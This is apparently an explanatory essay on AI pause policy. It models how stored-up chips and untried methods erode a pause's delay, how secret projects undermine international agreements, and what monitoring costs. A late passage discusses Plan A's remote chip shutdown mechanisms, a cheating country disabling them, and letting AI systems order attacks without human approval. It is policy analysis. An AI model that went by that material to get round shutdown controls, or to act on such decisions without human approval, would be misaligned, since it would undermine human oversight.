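Labs could use stored-up chips fastest. The chips can serve customers during a ban on training, then switch to training when it ends. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, customers and its own use. But Anthropic warns that some of its infrastructure might not suit its needs if they change. Chips that a government has connected with slow cables to prevent training would take longer to convert.

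Money takes longer to turn into progress, because renting existing chips only moves them from one lab to another. If a limit has also stopped the construction of chip factories, spending the saved money will at first mostly raise chip prices.

Methods are the easiest to store and copy. During a ban on large training runs, researchers could still develop methods on paper or test them on small models. Forethought points out that anyone who broke the Plan A agreement could start using all the methods it had forbidden almost immediately. Some of the methods would probably fail, since nobody would have tried them at full scale.

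AI Impacts doubts that labs would find many extra efficiency improvements just because they couldn't train larger models, since they already have good reason to look for them. But researchers who expect to have ten times as many chips next year may look for different improvements from researchers who expect no increase. The Chinese labs' record suggests that a chip shortage does affect what researchers work on.

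### How much of a one-year pause would last

The model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) can be used to calculate the effect of accumulated chips. In the model, a lab's compute doubles every six months, and its research speed rises with the square root of the compute it uses for research, so four times as many chips double the speed. Better AI also speeds up research, by a factor of ten between the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI. This takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, a figure Gan took from the AI Futures Project.

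Suppose the lab pauses for 12 months at the start of takeoff while its chips keep accumulating, then returns to using half of them for research. The growth in chips alone would double its research speed every year. The research it completes by month *t* without a pause is therefore proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, before counting the help from better AI. That help depends only on how capable the AI is, so it cancels out when comparing two labs that cover the same range of capability. The whole takeoff requires 2^(18/12) − 1, or about 1.83. A lab that starts at month 12 reaches that amount at month *T*:

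2^(T/12) − 2 = 1.83, so T ≈ 23.2

The lab finishes about 11.2 months after it resumes, instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays the finish by only about 5.2 months. This delay is a calculation from the paper's equations, not a figure Gan states. The first section's invented example also gave about five months, but the agreement is partly a coincidence, because that example treated better methods separately and left out AI that does research.

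The same calculation works for other pauses. The last column shows how much of its compute the lab could use for research after the pause without recovering any of the lost time.

| Pause at the start of takeoff | Takeoff after the pause | Net delay | Research share that preserves the whole delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None | 50% |
| 6 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months | 25% |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months | 12.5% |
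| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months | 3.1% |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months | 0.8% |

A long pause leaves a larger share of its delay in place, because a lab can make up at most the 18 months that takeoff would have taken without the pause. But takeoff is much faster after a long pause. If the pause lasted three years, AI would go from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts in less than four months.

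Gan shows how a lab could keep the full delay. After 12 months, the lab has four times as many chips, so one eighth of them can do as much research as half of them did before. If the lab keeps its research share at one eighth until the end of takeoff, it follows its old path 12 months late. The three eighths freed from research can go to safety research or customers.

The right research share after a pause depends on the lab's share before it, which Gan assumes was 50%. Gan notes that one leading lab's 2026 accounts show at least 73% of its compute spending went to things other than serving paying customers. If all of that went to making models more capable, the lab would have to cut its share to about 18% after a one-year pause, not 12.5%. The 5.2-month figure would stay the same as long as the lab returned to its old share.

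How fast the stock of chips grows during the pause matters more. If the stock also stayed flat for the year and then grew as before, the full 12-month delay would remain. If it doubled once during the pause instead of twice, the delay would be about 8.4 months. Some slowdown seems likely, since labs with older AI models would earn less and investors might order fewer chips. But the model leaves out any methods that researchers devise during the pause, and these would shorten the delay.

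### Why a secret project gets faster

An agreement between countries can also fail if one secretly breaks it. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models a leader and a follower that both stop improving their AI at the start of takeoff, while their stocks of chips keep growing. The gap between their AI systems stays the same, but a follower that starts a secret project later in the pause has more chips, so it needs less time to reach the leader's frozen level. It needs 12 months if it starts immediately, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.74 months if it starts after two years.

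The leader has to discover the project and respond within that time. Gan uses a simple game to work out whether an agreement is still worth keeping. Each country gets 2.5 points if both keep the agreement, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats without a response from its rival. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it resumes its own research and both countries are back in the race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the rival's chance of discovering it in time is at least 32%:

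(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1) ≈ 0.32

Each country gains 1.5 points from the agreement compared with a race, so it won't spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, 1.5 points pays for inspections that have about a 5% chance of finding a secret project in any given month. These inspections take 6.9 months to reach the 32% chance of detection needed to prevent cheating. After month 18.9 of the pause, the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, so enough monitoring to prevent cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

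| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| The follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader | Never worth starting |

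In the half-price case, the agreement doesn't fail at month 31.8, because a project that began after then would not catch up before the end of the planned 36-month pause that Gan assumes.

None of these dates is a forecast. Gan chose the points, the cost of monitoring and the growth rate of compute, and says no evidence guides some of the national values behind the points. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgements about China. Gan also assumes the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time shrank as chips accumulated, the agreement could stop being worthwhile at month 12.4.

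The points also imply milder dangers than the rest of the scenario does. If Gan instead uses its 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the leader would at first rather stay paused than join such a dangerous race, even after discovering that the follower had cheated. The follower would know this, so monitoring couldn't deter it. The agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4, once safety research had made a race less dangerous.

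The cheating country would not necessarily win. If the follower broke a 36-month pause at the start and the leader waited until the end, the follower would overtake the leader for a while, but the leader would still reach top-expert-dominating AI first, at month 39.6. The shrinking catch-up time is therefore dangerous mainly if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

If more chips speed up research, a secret project becomes faster as chips accumulate, and inspectors have less time to find it. This general point is more reliable than the dates. Plan A's five-year pause would last much longer than 18.9 months, but at the growth rates given in Plan A, the world's chips would increase only about tenfold during it. A tenfold increase takes 20 months in Gan's example. Plan A would also bring China closer to the United States in compute, which makes an agreement harder to sustain in Gan's model.

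### Making a delay last

#### Fewer new chips

Limiting chip production would stop most of the overhang from forming. In Gan's model, if the stock of chips stayed fixed during the pause, the full delay would last and the follower's catch-up time would stop shrinking. The effect would also continue after the limit ended, because manufacturers would need years to build the missing factories. AI Impacts similarly distinguishes caps on training runs, which can create an overhang, from measures that make compute more expensive, which clearly don't work in the same way.

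The limit might eventually have to cover ordinary electronics. According to Astral Codex Ten, governments following Plan A would act if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. They could make manufacturers trade a fixed number of production permits, require chips that can't train AI, or do both.

Limiting chip production would also leave customers with less AI to use and make hidden chips more valuable. Untried methods would still accumulate unless governments also restricted research, as Scher and colleagues propose. But limiting production is the only one of these remedies that prevents the extra chips from being made, so it depends least on what governments do later.

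#### Limits that rise gradually

AI Impacts prefers a ceiling that rises over time to one that stays fixed and then disappears. Gan's one-eighth rule sets a rising ceiling, because one eighth of a growing stock of compute also grows. Companies could keep buying chips and serving customers, and the unused capacity would not all become available on a single date.

A rising limit has a weakness, which is that the lab's unused compute remains available if the limit is lifted early. Suppose a lab pauses for 12 months, resumes with one eighth of its compute, and then goes back to one half six months later because a new government has repealed the rule. By Gan's equations, the delay shrinks from 12 months to about seven. A government could reduce the risk of a sudden jump by letting the share return to one half slowly, though the lab would still recover some of the lost time.

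#### Destroying chips after a breach

Plan A would let chips accumulate under the threat that they would be destroyed if a country broke the deal. AI Futures Project acknowledges that without this threat, unused compute could lead to a very fast takeoff when an agreement ended. It considers the threat less important for limits within one country, which wouldn't last as long.

The size of the danger depends on how much chips speed up research. Forethought uses an estimate that a hundredfold increase in compute makes takeoff 25 times as fast, while under Gan's square-root rule the same increase makes research ten times as fast. Forethought adds that the chips might create a danger that would not otherwise exist. A shortage of compute might have prevented a software-only singularity, but years of building data centres would have ended that shortage. More countries and companies would also have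 enough chips to start such a singularity.

To prevent this, governments would have to act extremely quickly. Under Plan A, each country's chips would stop working unless the other country kept sending them coded messages, and each country could also bomb the other's data centres. Forethought worries that even a few days might be too long. The cheating country could copy its new model and methods elsewhere before losing its data centres. It might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism in advance.

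Destroying the data centres wouldn't be enough either, because the cheating country could use its factories and robots to replace them. Both governments would have to be willing to destroy most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because each country would keep some chips in protected storage, and the United States, which had far more chips before the deal, would have far more in storage. Forethought calculates that China's compute would fall from half of the United States' to a tenth.

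Forethought suggests that governments could eventually let highly reliable AI systems order the attack without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy most of two economies. The response in Gan's game is to resume research, which is much less destructive and easier to believe, though it ends the delay.

### Pausing early or late

If labs catch up after a pause, an early pause may add time while AI is weak but take some away once AI is strong. In Gan's model, half of the capability gain comes in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. A 12-month pause at the start, followed by a return to full speed, cuts those three months to about two and gives a net delay of about 5.2 months. If the same pause comes a year into takeoff, the net delay is about 9.3 months because the lab has less time to use its extra chips.

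Like the AI Futures Project, AI Impacts would rather gain time late in the development of transformative AI than early, partly because researchers will know more by then about what the dangerous models look like. Early pauses may also use up a country's lead over its rivals, leaving it less able to slow down later.

However, a faster finish isn't necessarily more dangerous. In Gan's model, each month that a powerful AI is in use adds some danger, and a lab that catches up after a pause spends fewer months at each level. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points, but pauses that began after about month 13 would raise it. This result depends on the danger of training stronger models rising only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster than that, catching up could make an early pause harmful.

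Safety research during the pause makes a much larger difference. Gan calculates that a 12-month pause at the start could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if the lab moved its research compute to safety and afterwards kept to its old pace. A later start is better only if early safety research becomes less useful for stronger models. In one example, half the knowledge from early safety research is lost during takeoff and safety research becomes three times as productive. The best time to pause is then just over nine months into takeoff, but waiting until then lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%.

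The AI Futures Project is confident that a government should slow development aggressively from roughly the Automated Coder milestone onward. In August 2026 its members disagreed about whether to start earlier. Slowing down before the milestone mostly postpones it and adds less time to takeoff. But a government that waits may change its mind, or people may not agree that AI has reached the milestone until it has passed more dangerous ones. Early limits would also give officials practice in enforcing them. And if American labs are easy to break into, racing ahead could let China steal better models, so slowing down while improving security might leave the United States with a larger lead.
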